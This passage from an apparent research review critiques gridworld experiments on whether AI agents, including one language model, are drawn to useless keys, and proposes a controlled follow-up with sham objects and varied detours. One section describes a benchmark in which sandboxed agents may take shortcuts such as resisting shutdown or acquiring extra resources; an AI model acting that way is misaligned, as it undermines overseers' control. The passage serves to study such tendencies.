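Arghal and colleagues did not systematically vary how many extra steps it takes to get the key, but their two grids provide two points for comparison. In the two-path grid, the key requires no extra steps, and the log-odds of a pickup are 0.72. In the room without a door, it presumably requires a short detour, and the log-odds are −1.59. If both points lay on one choice curve, the log-odds would reach zero at 31% of the detour's length. For a four-step detour, the model would be equally likely to take or leave the key at about one and a quarter extra steps.

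This is a small willingness to take extra steps for the key, which is the kind of preference the test is meant to measure, but the estimate is fragile. If the model took the key's path 60% of the time without a key, removing that preference lowers the estimate to two thirds of a step. The model was also much less accurate in the two-path grid, so its noise scale τ was probably larger there, and the two points may not belong to the same curve. I would use the estimate to choose detour lengths for a new experiment, not as a measurement.

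### The prompt and the learned association

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. This is plausible for a model trained on large amounts of text, but their prompt also draws attention to keys. It has a section on how to pick up keys and open doors, and a warning, marked as important, that the agent must get the key before it can open the door. At every step, it states whether the agent is carrying the key. The researchers used this prompt for all three grids. If the model treats the instructions as hints about what to do, it might fetch the key because of them, even without a general attraction to keys.

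A tester could separate the two explanations by replacing the key with an object that has an invented name and the same description. If the model still makes detours for it, the prompt is enough to produce them. If the detours stop, the word "key" matters, as the conjecture implies.

The paper's analysis of the model's internal activations can't show whether the model represented keys as useful, or represented them at all. The networks that reconstructed the grid from these activations sorted cells only into agent, goal, wall, open space and padding, with no category for keys.

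### Shortcuts that help the agent

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests language-model agents on tasks closer to their ordinary work. Each agent works in a sandboxed terminal, where it can follow an official workflow or take a shortcut. The shortcut may preserve the agent's options or resources, keep it running, or help it finish the task under pressure. Some of the behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources, are standard examples of what an agent might do to achieve almost any goal.

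Because these shortcuts can be useful, an agent that takes one may value only what the shortcut helps it achieve. The benchmark therefore measures something different from a test with a useless key. However, it varies how useful the shortcut is, and a tester could add a condition in which the shortcut serves no purpose. If agents still acquired extra resources in that condition, at the expense of the task, the tester would need the same controls to distinguish valuation from habit and noise.

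### The smallest decisive follow-up

The three experiments with keys have complementary strengths, but none combines them.

| Control or measurement | Koch and colleagues | *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Arghal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless keys in the test | Half of them | At least 7 of 10 | The only key |
| Main measure | Description and return | Return | Pickup rate |
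| Sham object | No | No | No |
| Same map without the key | No | No | Two-path grid only |
| Detour length varied | No | No | Not systematically |
| Surplus keys added to training | No | Yes | No |
| Agents | Several training runs | Several training runs | One language model |

Arghal and colleagues already have the keyless runs for the two-path grid, so the easiest next step is to count how many of those runs crossed the key's cell. If the share is close to 67%, their strongest evidence of attraction to the key would disappear.

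If it was close to 50%, the tester would next put the key on one path and a sham on the other. The sham could be a jug, with a description in the prompt as long and as prominent as the key's. She would build 100 layouts and run each in its original and mirrored form, with the objects in both positions. These 400 runs are enough to detect a preference for the key of about 57% to 43%. She should record which object the model reaches first, so that later wandering doesn't count.

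She would then repeat the 400 runs twice, first with the key's path four steps longer and then with the sham's. The rough estimate above implies that the model should prefer the key when the paths are equal and give it up when it requires four extra steps. Choosing the key equally often in all three conditions would suggest a habit.

The last 400 runs would use equal paths and add a sentence to the prompt stating that neither object can help in this grid, to check whether the model had misunderstood the task. The whole experiment would take 1,600 runs of perhaps ten to twenty moves each, a modest amount of computing for a model of this size.

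A preference that persisted despite the sentence and changed with the path lengths would rule out unbiased noise, a general attraction to objects, and a habit that ignores path length. The result would still apply to only one model. To find out whether training on useful keys produces such a preference, the tester would have to repeat the experiment on small networks, some trained with surplus keys and some without.
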